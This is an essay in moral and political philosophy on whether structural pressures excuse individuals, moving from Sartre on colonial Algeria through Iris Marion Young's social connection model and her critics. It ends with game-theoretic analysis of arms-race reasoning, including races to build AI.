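Sartre applied his ideas about systems to politics before he had fully developed them. Tribune's *Sartre Against Imperialism* (2021) dates his first text dealing directly with the French empire as a system to 1947. In January 1956, during the Algerian war of independence, he spoke at an antiwar meeting in Paris, and his speech appeared that year as "Colonialism Is a System". Against reformers who thought a few greedy settlers had spoiled a decent enterprise, he argued that there are no good colonists and wicked ones,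 only colonists. Even when an employer was kind, the system still needed cheap land and labour to send cheap produce to France.

Sartre said that the settlers in Algeria had been manufactured by their function and their interests, which, taken alone, sounds like an excuse for all of them. But he also warned his audience against thinking of an abstract mechanism, because the system existed in about a million settlers who thought, spoke and acted on its principles. In a footnote he declined to count minor officials and European workers as colonists, and called them both innocent victims and beneficiaries of the regime. He was therefore already distinguishing people by their power and what they gained, though he refused to do so by how kind they were.

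Sartre answers this more fully in a part of the *Critique* available separately as *Racism and Colonialism as Praxis and Process* (Sartre 1960). A big landowner in Algeria could truthfully say that he forced nobody to work for him. Unemployed and underfed labourers came to him of their own accord and undercut one another, and wages settled at a level that neither he nor they controlled. Sartre accepts this description and then asks how it came to be true. French soldiers had massacred people in the conquest that began in 1830. Merchants backed by the state had imposed French property law on Muslim communities, he says, "the better to rob them". The army and the administration went on breaking up any group that might have resisted. He concludes that low wages had become necessary only because deliberate oppression had produced the conditions that made them so, and was still renewing those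 conditions every day.

This argument damages the plea of compulsion more than accusing the speaker of lying does. The landowner may be right that he cannot pay much more than his neighbours do, and still be helping to keep down the wages they all pay. According to Sartre, the settlers wanted no political change. Full rights for Algerians would have ended the low wages just as surely as independence, so the settlers opposed both and told France that only they knew the Arabs. The cotton masters similarly blamed competition for long hours and fought the law that would have shortened them for everyone.

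Sartre also denies that colonial policy simply followed from what French capitalism needed. France had no settled plan for Algeria before 1880. The plan that emerged owed much to identifiable people, including the economist Paul Leroy-Beaulieu, who wrote a book in favour of colonisation, the politician Jules Ferry, and the founders of the first colonial banks. Other French interests fought the policy bitterly, and its promoters had to win them over with propaganda and military victories. For Sartre, an economic interest is an "empty exigency" until somebody organises to satisfy it. The people who organised colonisation can hardly claim that the system compelled them, since they were helping to create it.

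Sartre anticipates the reply that the French bourgeoisie of that period could not have imagined treating Algerians any other way, since men who thought of their own workers as less than human would hardly think better of a distant enemy. He agrees that capitalism had brutalised these men and that they were products of the system, but he says that "these products are also agents".

Sartre makes the same point about employers in France after 1848. In June of that year the government moved to close the workshops that had given relief work to the unemployed of Paris. Workers put up barricades, and the army killed thousands of them. In his view, later employers grew up with the results, including hatred and fear between the classes, and perpetuated them in how they ran their firms. He accuses French business of deliberately holding production down, partly for fear of a larger working class. If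 he is right, these employers could stay small and survive, so they did not face the exigency that drove the mill owner of 1830, who had to expand or go under.

The case against the colonial system is stronger than the case against every individual in it. Sartre's refusal to separate good colonists from bad ones makes sense as a warning to reformers, since better manners would not have returned any land, but it is too crude as a judgment of individuals. Fernand Iveton, a European worker born in Algiers, joined the independence movement, and the French authorities guillotined him in 1957 for planting a bomb that never went off. Sartre wrote an angry article about the execution. Iveton was not a colonist under Sartre's footnote, but he grew up among settlers and heard the same racism they did. Hearing such things all their lives can make it harder for people to choose decently, but not impossible.

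Sartre also applied this standard to politicians. *Insurgency as situated invention*, a philosophical article on the *Critique*, describes his quarrel with the historian Daniel Guérin. Guérin had explained the war policy of the Girondins, a faction in the French Revolution, by the interests of the merchants who stood to gain from fighting England. Sartre complained that Guérin had dissolved real men in a bath of sulphuric acid. The Girondins sometimes acted against the interests that supposedly governed them, and an explanation that leaves out their decisions cannot explain why.

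### Getting out of the queue

The members of a series are powerless only as long as each acts alone. Sartre's example of people overcoming this powerlessness is the Paris crowd of July 1789. Rumours spread that royal troops were surrounding the city. People who had been strangers the day before saw from one another's flight and anger that they were all under threat, took up arms and stormed the Bastille. Sartre calls such a crowd a fused group. Each member treats what the others do as part of a common action, whereas the commuter on the Place Saint-Germain treats the other passengers as competitors for a seat.

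A fused group tends to fall apart when the danger passes. To make it last, its members have to bind themselves with a pledge, and Sartre is frank that force must back it. Each member fears that someone will defect and knows that he could do so himself. The group replaces fear of the enemy with fear of its own punishments. Later it acquires offices and rules, and its members may end up as isolated and helpless before their own organisation as they were in the queue.

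This helps explain why the voluntary agreement among the Blackburn manufacturers of 1871 to run shorter hours broke down when the richer firms used it to expand. The manufacturers had not given anyone the means to punish a firm that cheated, which a state has. Although Sartre regards the state as an organ of the ruling class, he says that it sees further than the individual members of that class and sometimes has to force a social policy on them for their own good. Britain's factory laws are a good example.

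An owner who cites seriality as an excuse is therefore describing a condition he could try to end. The harder that would be, the less this counts against him. Ten mill owners who dine at the same club can meet next week, and may already have a trade association that lobbies for them. Ten thousand labourers looking for work in a country under military occupation risk prison if they organise. Sartre would call both a series, so the label alone does not show how much either could do about it.

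### Total responsibility and real compulsion

In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre wrote that a man called up to fight in a war is as responsible for it as if he had declared it, because he could always have deserted or killed himself. Critics found this monstrous. The Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in 1948 that a theory on which victims remain free in the hands of their executioners is very convenient for executioners. The lecture notes *Critical Points* (2017) raise a logical difficulty: if human beings are free by nature, why would they need to become free? Pleas of compulsion face the same difficulty. If nothing ever compels anyone, the labourer's plea fails along with the landowner's, but if the practico-inert does compel people, the landowner can also use it as an excuse.

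In *Sartre and Marxist Existentialism*, the philosopher Thomas Flynn uses collective responsibility as the test case for whether Sartre can combine existentialism with Marxism. An existentialist wants to hold people responsible for what they do, while a Marxist explains their actions by social causes, and a theory of how whole classes come to be responsible has to satisfy both. Flynn thinks Sartre passes the test, and that the ethics of Sartre's early work is consistent with the Marxism of his later work.

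Sartre's texts support Flynn's view in two ways. First, when Sartre spoke of total responsibility in 1943, he defined responsibility as the awareness of being the author of something. A person can be the author of an act and deserve little blame for it, as the law recognises in cases of duress. Second, the practico-inert in the *Critique* has only the power that people's actions give it. In a passage that Banaji translates, Sartre says that capital speaks through the mouths of capitalists, but that capitalists also sustain and produce capital through their project of making a profit. On this account, a system can compel people without replacing them as agents. In *Sartre and Marx*, André Gorz explains that this mattered to Sartre politically because, if the logic of history came from beyond individuals, its truth would lie outside human history.

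Bernard Harcourt, in *Introduction to Sartre's Critique of Dialectical Reason (1960)*, also asks how Sartre could reconcile his Marxism with his continuing existentialism. Part of the answer is that his existentialism changed, because he came to find some of his early statements hard to believe. In a 1969 interview with the *New Left Review*, he said he had been astonished to reread his old claim that a person is always free to choose whether to be a traitor. He now saw freedom more narrowly, as the small movement by which a thoroughly conditioned person does not give back exactly what conditioning gave them.

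That revision makes the theory more believable but less useful for assigning blame. A landowner and a day labourer both have this small freedom, and Sartre has no measure of how much each could do with it. His account of Algeria supplies the facts such a measure would need. The labourer who refused a starvation wage went hungry while someone else took the job. The landowner could pay more out of his profits and stop asking Paris for soldiers.

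## What does Iris Marion Young ask of the powerful, and does she ask too little?

Sartre did not measure how much a landowner or a labourer could do with their freedom. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used parts of his theory to work out what people in different positions should do about an unjust structure. On her view, a company director might be guilty of nothing and still owe the workers at the far end of his supply chain a serious effort to change how the trade works. Her critics have wondered whether this is too lenient on the director.

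### Sandy's search for a flat

Young's best-known example comes from her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003). Sandy, a single mother of two, rents a flat in a run-down city building. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer. The few flats near the mall are far too expensive. Most of the flats she can afford are across the city from her job or in places where she fears for her children's safety, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years.

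After two months Sandy settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, where she will sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. She spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent to secure the flat. She does not have the money, and she may soon be homeless.

Nobody in this story sets out to harm Sandy, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young retold the story in a book she left unfinished, which was published in 2011. Risse's (2011) review, which shares the book's title, *Responsibility for Justice*, mentions that in this version Sandy also meets some discrimination as a single mother. That discrimination is a wrong that someone committed, but a married couple on the same income would have faced the same rents and deposit.

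Young grants that the landlord did not have to sell the building and could have helped Sandy find another flat. She still acquits him of blame, because law and custom expect nothing of the kind from landlords. Since she admits that he had a choice, she is not excusing him on grounds of compulsion. Her defence is also odd, because she argues elsewhere in the lecture that people produce structural injustice precisely by following accepted rules, yet she excuses the landlord by appealing to norms that she thinks ought to change.

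She also has a reason that does not depend on norms. Well-off young professionals want to live near the centre, investors back developers who convert old buildings for them, and each conversion makes cheap flats a little scarcer. Nobody can work out how much of the shortage comes from each decision. This argument is convincing about the shortage, but less so about Sandy's eviction, which followed from a single sale by one man.

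### Can an outcome be unjust if nobody intended it?

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have denied that Sandy suffers an injustice. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust, and that nobody allocates market incomes and prices, which result from the choices of millions of people who know almost nothing about one another. He admitted that the same distribution would often look very unjust if somebody had allocated it. He also accepted a guaranteed minimum income for people who could not earn enough. But he would have called Sandy's situation a misfortune and held that a landlord or developer had no injustice to answer for.

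Young agrees that nobody intended the result, but she thinks it is unlike a lightning strike because people's ordinary dealings cause it and anyone can predict it. A prosperous city with no large-scale non-profit housing will have too few decent cheap flats.

Hayek's argument works well against people who talk about "society" as if it were a person who had treated Sandy badly. It works less well once people know a rule's results, because keeping a rule is also conduct. Suppose a suburban council learns that its ban on blocks of flats is pricing out the people who work in local shops, and votes to keep the ban. The council has acted, and we can ask whether it acted justly. Hayek usually replied that just rules are general and do not aim at particular results for particular people, but a rule permitting blocks of flats is as general as one forbidding them.

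Estlund takes a position between Hayek's and Young's. His *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?* (2020) examines how injustice relates to wrongdoing and individual guilt. Bulgan and Gentile report in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (2024) that, in the version published in 2024, he compares structural harms to natural disasters and questions whether resentment makes sense where nobody has done wrong. He still regards structural injustice as an essential concept. On this view, Sandy may have nobody to resent, but her situation is bad and other people ought to change it.

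### Two models of responsibility

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. To hold a person liable, we show that they caused a harm, acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Someone who acted involuntarily, or whose ignorance was excusable, usually deserves less blame or none. A plea of compulsion belongs to this model because it is a response to an accusation.

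Her alternative is the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results shares a responsibility to change it. She calls this political responsibility. Compulsion is a much weaker excuse under this model. An owner who proves that he could not have acted differently has shown that he is not to blame, but he still shares the responsibility because he is part of the process.

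Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, lists five features that set political responsibility apart from liability, and illustrates most of them with sweatshops:

- It does not isolate culprits. A court that convicts one suspect usually clears the rest, but convicting a factory manager who had workers beaten does not release the company whose clothes he makes.
- It puts normal conditions in question. We usually think of a crime as a departure from an acceptable background. In many places where sweatshops exist, the background includes such high unemployment that each bad job attracts several applicants.
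- It looks mainly forward, because the harm is still going on. Young expects that for every sweatshop that closes, two more will open somewhere else.
- It is shared. Each participant bears it personally, but nobody can pick out their own part of the result.
- People can discharge it only by acting together, since one shopper who boycotts a brand will not change the factories.

In the 2003 lecture, Young had listed discretion instead of collective action. People with a political responsibility must do something about the injustice but may decide what to do.

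Young did not want her own model to replace the liability model. She says we should punish factory owners who break labour law, and that governments in the United States have no excuse for failing to enforce it. In an essay in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024), Catherine Lu shows why we need both models. Gilbert Paul Jordan, a barber in Vancouver, offered poor women, most of them Indigenous, money to drink until they died of alcohol poisoning. His victims included Mary Johns, who died in 1982 at age 29. Although several women had been found dead in his shop, a court convicted him of manslaughter for only one death, and he served six years.

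Lu argues that Canadian police and courts may be less diligent in protecting women like Johns, and that killers know it. In her view, other Canadians' responsibility concerns the conditions that leave Indigenous women exposed to men like Jordan, and it differs in kind from that of minor accomplices in his crimes. Locking him up for life would not have changed those conditions.

### The clothing chain

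Most of the pleas in Young's 2005 paper come from the clothing trade. She describes how J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, bought clothes made in the Philippines. Penney ordered from an American importer, who passed Penney's specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised several small factories, and these sent some of the sewing to people working at home. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers' wages often came to less than 6 per cent of the retail price.

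According to Young, firms at every layer of such a chain believe they operate close to the margin, and the firm above usually presses them to deliver cheaply. The factory owner says he can't afford better ventilation or time off for his workers because competitors would undercut him. Young finds this plausible, since small subcontractors in poor countries are often close to insolvency, but the big retailers usually make "handsome profits".

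The same claim can therefore be true when one firm makes it and false when another does. Suppose a shirt sells for $50. The subcontractor receives $8, pays $2.50 in wages and $5.30 for cloth and everything else, and keeps 20 cents. The retailer pays $20 for the finished shirt, spends $22 on shops, staff and advertising, and keeps $8. Doubling the wages would cost $2.50 a shirt. The subcontractor would then lose $2.30 on every shirt and soon close. The retailer could cover the whole increase and still keep $5.50, or raise the price by 5 per cent.

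The retailer could not necessarily double the wages next week, because the extra $2.50 would have to pass through an importer, an exporter and a contractor, any of whom might keep it. In this example the retailer has the money, but a subcontractor with none controls the wages. The retailer could change that by buying from fewer factories and dealing with them directly. Young gives no profit figures for particular companies, so one has to check a retailer's plea against its accounts. J.C. Penney, for instance, filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

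Governments make the same plea. Some poor countries have set up export zones where factories are exempt from ordinary taxes and regulations. Their officials say their countries need the jobs and investors would otherwise go to another poor country. Young accepts that they have "some justification". International economic experts often advised them to create the zones, and pressure from lenders such as the International Monetary Fund to cut public spending left them less able to inspect factories. She allows the United States no excuse because it was under no such pressure.

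### What each participant should do

If everyone in the chain shares responsibility, that includes the retailer, the shopper and the seamstress. In her book, Young proposes four parameters for deciding what each should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Power is the capacity to influence the process. A retailer that orders from thousands of factories has a great deal of power, while a single shopper has almost none. Privilege is what a person gains from the structure. A well-paid shopper is privileged even without power, because she benefits from cheap clothes and could pay more without hardship. Interest is a stake in ending the injustice. The workers have the strongest interest, and they also know what goes on inside the factories. Young therefore says they share the responsibility. This would be an insult under the liability model, but in her model it does not imply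 that they are at fault. She adds that where employers dismiss, beat or kill people who organise, workers can act only with outside support.

Collective ability is the capacity to draw on existing organisations, such as unions, universities or town councils. In 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted to buy its employees' clothing, a larger order than any one shopper could have placed, only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

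The parameters do not determine anyone's precise share of responsibility. In 2005 Young wrote that power helps to distinguish degrees of responsibility, but in the book she resists dividing and measuring responsibility. The parameters do place the greatest demands on firms like the retailer, which has power, privilege and trade associations through which it could act. But the retailer's interest usually lies in keeping costs down. Young knew this, and relied on citizens to motivate such firms through criticism and public pressure.

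### Reification and other ways of avoiding responsibility

Young's book also describes four ways people avoid political responsibility, which Malpas (2013) lists in another review, *Responsibility for justice*: they reify social processes, deny any connection with the injustice, insist that they owe something only to those closest to them, or say that putting it right is somebody else's job.

Reification matters most for pleas of compulsion. To reify a social process is to treat it as a thing or a natural force, when it consists of what people do. The Marxist philosopher György Lukács popularized the term in the 1920s. A factory owner who says that "the market" sets wages, as if it were a force like the wind, is reifying the market.

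Young's account of structures explains what is wrong with this. In the 2003 lecture, she says that structures exist only in people's actions and interactions. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because so many others think they are safer and more comfortable than the city. As those people move out, better schools and shops follow them. The city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less safe, so the belief comes true. Rents in the popular suburbs rise beyond what Sandy can pay. She has to take these rents as given, but they would fall if enough people and councils behaved differently.

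Young accepts that the constraints are real, and she uses Sartre's idea of the practico-inert to explain why they are often so hard to change. For example, planners decided long ago where to put the motorways and rail lines, and those decisions still determine how long it takes Sandy to get to work. She also adopts his idea of counter-finality, but much less of his anger. Sartre named the men who had organised the colonisation of Algeria, whereas Young studies the past to learn how a structure formed and says that the purpose is not to find perpetrators.

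Suppose a factory owner says, "Wages here are two dollars a day, and I can't pay three." If his competitors all pay two, he may be right. But if he adds that nothing can be done, that is reification. Wages may be two dollars because the government exempted the zone from the minimum wage, because retailers move their orders whenever costs rise, and because the local owners, perhaps including him, share a blacklist of union organisers. People made each of these arrangements and keep them going. So even if he can't raise his workers' wages on his own, he could support a minimum wage that binds his competitors too, and stop using the blacklist if he does use it.

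Exposing a reification therefore shows that the speaker has drawn the wrong conclusion from his plea, though the plea itself may still be true. The criticism doesn't apply to an owner who says that he can't pay three dollars this year and is campaigning for a law that would make everyone pay it, because he hasn't reified anything.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown, co-editor of the collection in which Lu's essay appears, thinks that Young goes too far in saying that structures exist only in action. A landlord has power over Sandy before he does anything to her, McKeown argues, because property law gives him the right to sell and the courts and police enforce it. If a structure were only what people are doing at the moment, it would also be hard to explain why one person's change of behaviour makes no difference to the housing market. This correction is useful because, although people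 can change the market, treating it as a mere habit underestimates how much work that will take.

The other evasions also start from something true. A retailer that denies any connection to a factory in Manila may be right that it neither owns the factory nor hires its workers. Young answers with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that we have obligations to the people whose activity we take for granted in our own plans. A retailer that orders 10,000 shirts, for example, relies on people to sew them. A factory manager who says she must put her own staff first has a real duty to them, but she can fulfill that duty and still sign a petition.

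"It is the government's job" is perhaps the most tempting excuse, because Young says the state is the proper agent to guarantee minimum standards. But the state may then pass responsibility to the investors, just as the factory owner has already passed it to the exporter and the exporter to the retailer. When Steinbeck's tenant asked whom he should shoot, he was referred from one party to another in much the same way.

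### Does this let the powerful off?

In the 2005 paper, Young says that when the heads of multinational retailers hear activists blaming them for sweatshop conditions, they "rightly become indignant". She thinks it is usually inappropriate to blame people so far removed from the harm. She also worries that, in practice, people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and that in a structure as complicated as the clothing trade they will always find somebody. Public debate then fills with resentment and nobody acts.

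The worry that blame only causes resentment is reasonable about shoppers, who can easily stop listening, but less persuasive about companies with a brand to protect. Campaigners blamed Nike loudly in the 1990s, and in 1998 its chief executive, Phil Knight, promised a higher minimum age for workers and cleaner air in its suppliers' factories. One case does not show that blame usually works, but it does show that blame can do more than cause resentment. Young seems to have felt this herself. Risse quotes the end of her chapter on global justice, where she calls on citizens for "a measure of indignation", and it is difficult to be indignant at people without blaming them for something.

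The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a more basic objection in her foreword to Young's book. She argued that someone who has a responsibility and does not take it up is guilty of that failure once the time for acting has passed. Suppose a retailer's directors learn in 2005 that several of their suppliers block the fire exits. Young would say they have a responsibility to work with others to change this. If they have done nothing by 2015, it would be strange to tell them only that they have a responsibility for the future.

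Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, defends Young with the case of Rosa, who rents a house in suburban London because she works in the centre. As a tenant, she takes part in a housing market that leaves some people homeless. She could campaign for affordable housing, but she is connected just as distantly to many other injustices, and Browne asks whether she must take up 2,000 of them, or 20,000. If Rosa is guilty of every injustice she neglects, guilt becomes so common that we can no longer use it to decide what to do.

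Browne's argument is a better defence of Rosa than of the retailer. Rosa's connection with homelessness is one of thousands, and she has no special means of acting on it. The retailer deals with clothing factories every day and employs people to choose them. Browne also suggests that political responsibility is "imperfect", like a duty to give to charity, which leaves us free to choose when and to whom we give. But a rich man who never gives anything has failed in that duty. Young says much the same in her lecture, that people must carry out their responsibilities and can choose only how. Nussbaum's objection therefore still applies to anyone who does nothing at all, but not necessarily to Rosa if she works against some other injustice.

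Goodin and Barry (2021), in *Responsibility for structural injustice*, also question Young's separation of past from future. As Bulgan and Gentile summarise them, they ask why anyone would feel bound by a responsibility if they knew they would later be absolved for ignoring it. They also find an inconsistency. If the difficulty of tracing my contribution is a reason not to hold me responsible for the past, it seems an equally good reason not to hold me responsible for the future.

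In a conference paper, Russell (2026) keeps Young's broad idea of political responsibility but not her reluctance to blame. Russell argues that citizens and institutions have "duties of superintendence", second-order duties that fall especially on states and other powerful actors who regulate social life. Someone who neglects such a duty can deserve blame even if no individual is culpable for directly causing the harm. On this account, a labour minister who never sends out inspectors would not be excused by the fact that she has never run a sweatshop.

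### McKeown's three kinds of structural injustice

McKeown thinks Young's leniency comes from paying too little attention to power. Like Lukes, she asks who could have acted otherwise. Structures give people in some positions more "elbow room" than others. A landlord can charge less than the market rent, though he loses money by doing so. McKeown therefore divides structural injustice according to what powerful agents could foresee, what they could do about it and what they wanted.

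| Kind | Do powerful agents intend the injustice? | Is it foreseeable? | Could powerful agents remedy it? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | Lack of decent housing |
| Deliberate | Yes, because they benefit | Yes | Yes, but they keep it going | Sweatshops |

Young held that nobody is to blame for a structural injustice as such. McKeown accepts this only for pure structural injustice. In the other two kinds, she says, powerful agents who could have put things right bear moral responsibility, while ordinary people bear only the political responsibility that Young described.

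Her account suggests a different reading of Sandy's case. McKeown cites *Evicted* (2016), the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee. Desmond reports that in American housing courts about 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer and 90 per cent of tenants do not. A programme in the South Bronx that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. Desmond also proposes housing vouchers for all low-income families. A government that knows about remedies like these can't describe homelessness as an unforeseeable result of the market.

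McKeown blames landlords as well as the government, but her own criterion fits landlords less well. A landlord who lowers his rents helps his tenants and does nothing about the housing shortage. He can avoid a particular eviction, but only a government, or landlords acting together, could remedy the injustice. He may well deserve blame for evicting Sandy, but not for the state of the housing market.

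McKeown argues that multinational clothing companies actively work to keep labour cheap by lobbying, writing weak codes of conduct for their own industry and misleading consumers. If so, an executive who says that competition forces his company to use sweatshops is describing a pressure that the company pays people to maintain. Sartre made the same objection to the settlers in Algeria.

Pure structural injustice may not exist. McKeown suggests climate change as a possible example because stopping it may require replacing an economic system that depends on growth, which no single agent can do. But by her definition a pure injustice must be unforeseeable, and scientists have been predicting the harm from carbon emissions for decades. She also says that states and companies could do far more about climate change and may be blameworthy for not doing so. If even climate change does not qualify,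 almost every structural injustice involves someone powerful who deserves blame, and Young's main claim applies to very few cases.

Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, admires McKeown's book but complains that she never explains what she means by intention, although her classification depends on it. He cites Michael Bratman, who distinguishes what a person intends from the side effects she knowingly brings about. In the clothing trade, for example, a retailer that always buys from the cheapest supplier foresees that the workers will be poor, but would not mind if they became rich by some other means. A retailer that lobbies against a higher minimum wage needs wages to stay low for its plan to work. Only the second clearly fits McKeown's category of deliberate structural injustice. The first might still be to blame under her avoidable category, if it had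 the power to do something.

Bufacchi also objects that once somebody intends an injustice, it is no longer structural and becomes a case of one person wronging another. Other reviewers have similar doubts. According to Bulgan and Gentile, Rossella De Bernardi asks whether the label "structural" still fits an injustice that particular agents cause or could change. Mara Marin fears that McKeown relies too much on the powerful to bring about change that may require many people with less power to act together.

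Marin's point is good, and McKeown's own example of the trade union supports it. Whether to call the injustice structural seems a less serious question. McKeown argues that a company has power over seamstresses only because many others back it up, including governments, courts, banks and customers. If one brand went out of business, the same cheap labour would still be available to its competitors. An injustice can therefore be structural in how it persists even though some people maintain it on purpose.

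### What nobody can trace

Browne, by contrast, counts an injustice as structural only if nobody can trace it to particular agents. Lobbying against a minimum wage is traceable, so she would classify it as an ordinary wrong that happens alongside structural injustice. She and McKeown can thus agree that the lobbyist is to blame while disagreeing about whether to call the result structural injustice.

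Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald (2016) think Young gave up on blame too early. Suppose ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, although five of them could have moved it. No single push was necessary, but we can hold all ten liable. Barry and Macdonald think people can be liable for a harm they didn't intend if they could reasonably have foreseen it and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. Browne replies that Young's liability model already covers the people on the hill, since we know who they are, and that structural injustice is far more diffuse.

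She is right about the rock, but Barry and Macdonald's test is still useful for judging pleas of compulsion. It considers how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently, and so how much slack the agent had. The result would be different for the subcontractor and the retailer of the $50 shirt.

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni offers a case closer to everyday life. A man is wired to a machine with fifty million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. He can't feel the effect of any single switch, but together they cause him severe pain. The householders know this, and they can avoid it only by sitting in the dark or by organising to have the network rewired. Sangiovanni argues that they are at fault if they are indifferent. Browne again answers that the connection is too easy to trace. Neither of them says much about the company that runs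 the network. A householder can fairly plead that she needs light and can't rewire a country by herself, but the company could not use that excuse.

Browne adds that harms we cannot trace now may become traceable. Fifty years ago, most people who burned fuel had no idea that they were changing the climate. Once scientists had traced the effect, we could hold people morally responsible for some of their actions, and legislators could turn some of those responsibilities into law. She concludes that a harm nobody can trace today may become somebody's fault later. Powerful actors who plead that their part in a harm is too remote to establish should therefore worry. We should also be suspicious of some of these pleas, because powerful actors can make their part harder to trace. Young reports that Nordstrom, another American department store chain, had more than 50,000 contractors and subcontractors.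 A company that spreads its orders so widely may not know who sewed a particular shirt, but it chose to buy shirts that way.

### Does taking part create the responsibility?

All sides in these disputes assume that people owe something because they contribute to the injustice. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), Mattias Gunnemyr argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. Participation does seem insufficient in some cases. A garment worker who buys her children the cheapest clothes she can find takes part in the trade that exploits her, but the purchase hardly explains why she should join a union.

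Young deliberately based responsibility on participation, meaning something that people had done. She drew on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, but Malpas points out that for Arendt citizens are responsible for what their government does simply because they belong to the political community. He accuses Young of conflating membership with participation. A passage from Young's book that Browne quotes suggests that Young saw the difference, since she calls it "a mystification" to hold people responsible for mere membership.

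The problem with that choice is clearest when a powerful actor leaves. Suppose a retailer has bought from the same town for twenty years and pushed prices down every season. A newspaper then exposes the conditions in the factories, and the retailer moves its orders to another country. If responsibility came only from taking part in the process now, the retailer would owe the town nothing once it left, while the seamstresses it left without work would still owe each other solidarity. Young could answer that twenty years of buying still count as a connection. But then the retailer's responsibility rests on what it did in the past, as it would under the liability model.

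## Is it an excuse that a rival would have done it anyway?

A retailer accused of driving down wages in a garment town has a reply that does not depend on whether taking part creates responsibility. If it had not ordered the cheap shirts, a competitor would have, and the seamstresses would have earned no more. Arms exporters reason in the same way, and so do governments and companies that are building powerful AI. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

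1. If I hold back, my rival will go ahead anyway.
2. Holding back alone will therefore prevent no harm, and it may make things worse if my rival is less careful than I am.
3. Holding back will cost me a great deal.
4. Nobody is obliged to make a costly sacrifice that does no good.
5. So I am not obliged to hold back.

If the argument works, it is a justification and not merely an excuse.

Critics disagree about which premise fails. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), both about AI, attack premise 1 because what a rival does depends partly on what it expects from us. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argues in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that premise 2 is false more often than people think. Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart), rejects the idea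 behind premise 4, that an act matters morally only through the difference it makes to the outcome. Thomas Hobbes accepts the argument in some cases but sets a high standard for premise 3, as does the ethicist Ronald Green in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991).

### Two kinds of race

Suppose you and a rival must each choose between racing and restraint without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is your payoff and the second is your rival's. Higher numbers are better.

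The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your rival holds back, you get 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If your rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing earns you one more point in both cases, so you don't need to guess what your rival will do. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each by holding back.

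The second table is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint is now worth 4, and racing alone is worth 3.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here you would rather restrain if your rival restrains, and race if your rival races. Let p be the chance that your rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. For example, if you think there is a 60 per cent chance that your rival will restrain, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40 per cent, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8.

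Someone who races in an assurance game may still have a good excuse, because racing is the best reply to a rival who races. But her excuse depends on what she believed about her rival, so we can ask what evidence she had and whether she tried to get more. These questions don't matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where she would have raced whatever she believed.

Neither table shows whether anybody was compelled. The payoff of 0 for restraining alone could represent bankruptcy or a slightly disappointing year, and racing would leave the owner better off in either case. An owner can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma and still be easily able to absorb the loss from restraining alone.

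### When the race itself is dangerous

Some races put everyone at risk, including the winner. Return to the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that racing may cause a disaster that costs each side L, no matter who sets it off. One racer brings it about with chance q, and a second racer adds r to that chance. Your own payoffs become:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 3 | 0 − qL |
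| You race | 4 − qL | 1 − (q + r)L |

If your rival holds back, holding back is better for you when 3 > 4 − qL, that is, when qL > 1. If your rival races, holding back is better when −qL > 1 − (q + r)L. You face the qL part of the danger whatever you do, so it cancels out, leaving the condition rL > 1.

Suppose the disaster would lose you 20 points, one racer creates a 10 per cent chance of it, and a second racer adds 2 percentage points. Then qL is 2 and rL is 0.4. Against a restrained rival, you now get 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. Against a racing rival, you get −2 by holding back and −1.4 by racing. The danger has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which holding back is better if the chance that your rival will hold back exceeds 37.5 per cent. If a second racer adds 6 percentage points instead, racing against a racing rival gives you −2.2, so holding back is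 better even if you are certain that your rival will race.

When someone pleads that a rival is already building a technology, a critic must therefore show that a second project adds enough danger of its own, not just that the technology is terribly dangerous. Anyone who pleads that the danger is there anyway is claiming that r, the added danger, is small, and the worse the disaster, the smaller r has to be. If the disaster would be a loss of 1,000 points, r must be less than a tenth of one per cent. A company head who warns that AI could kill everyone but says he must race because others are racing needs to believe either that his own project adds almost nothing to the danger or that losing the race would itself be close to a catastrophe.

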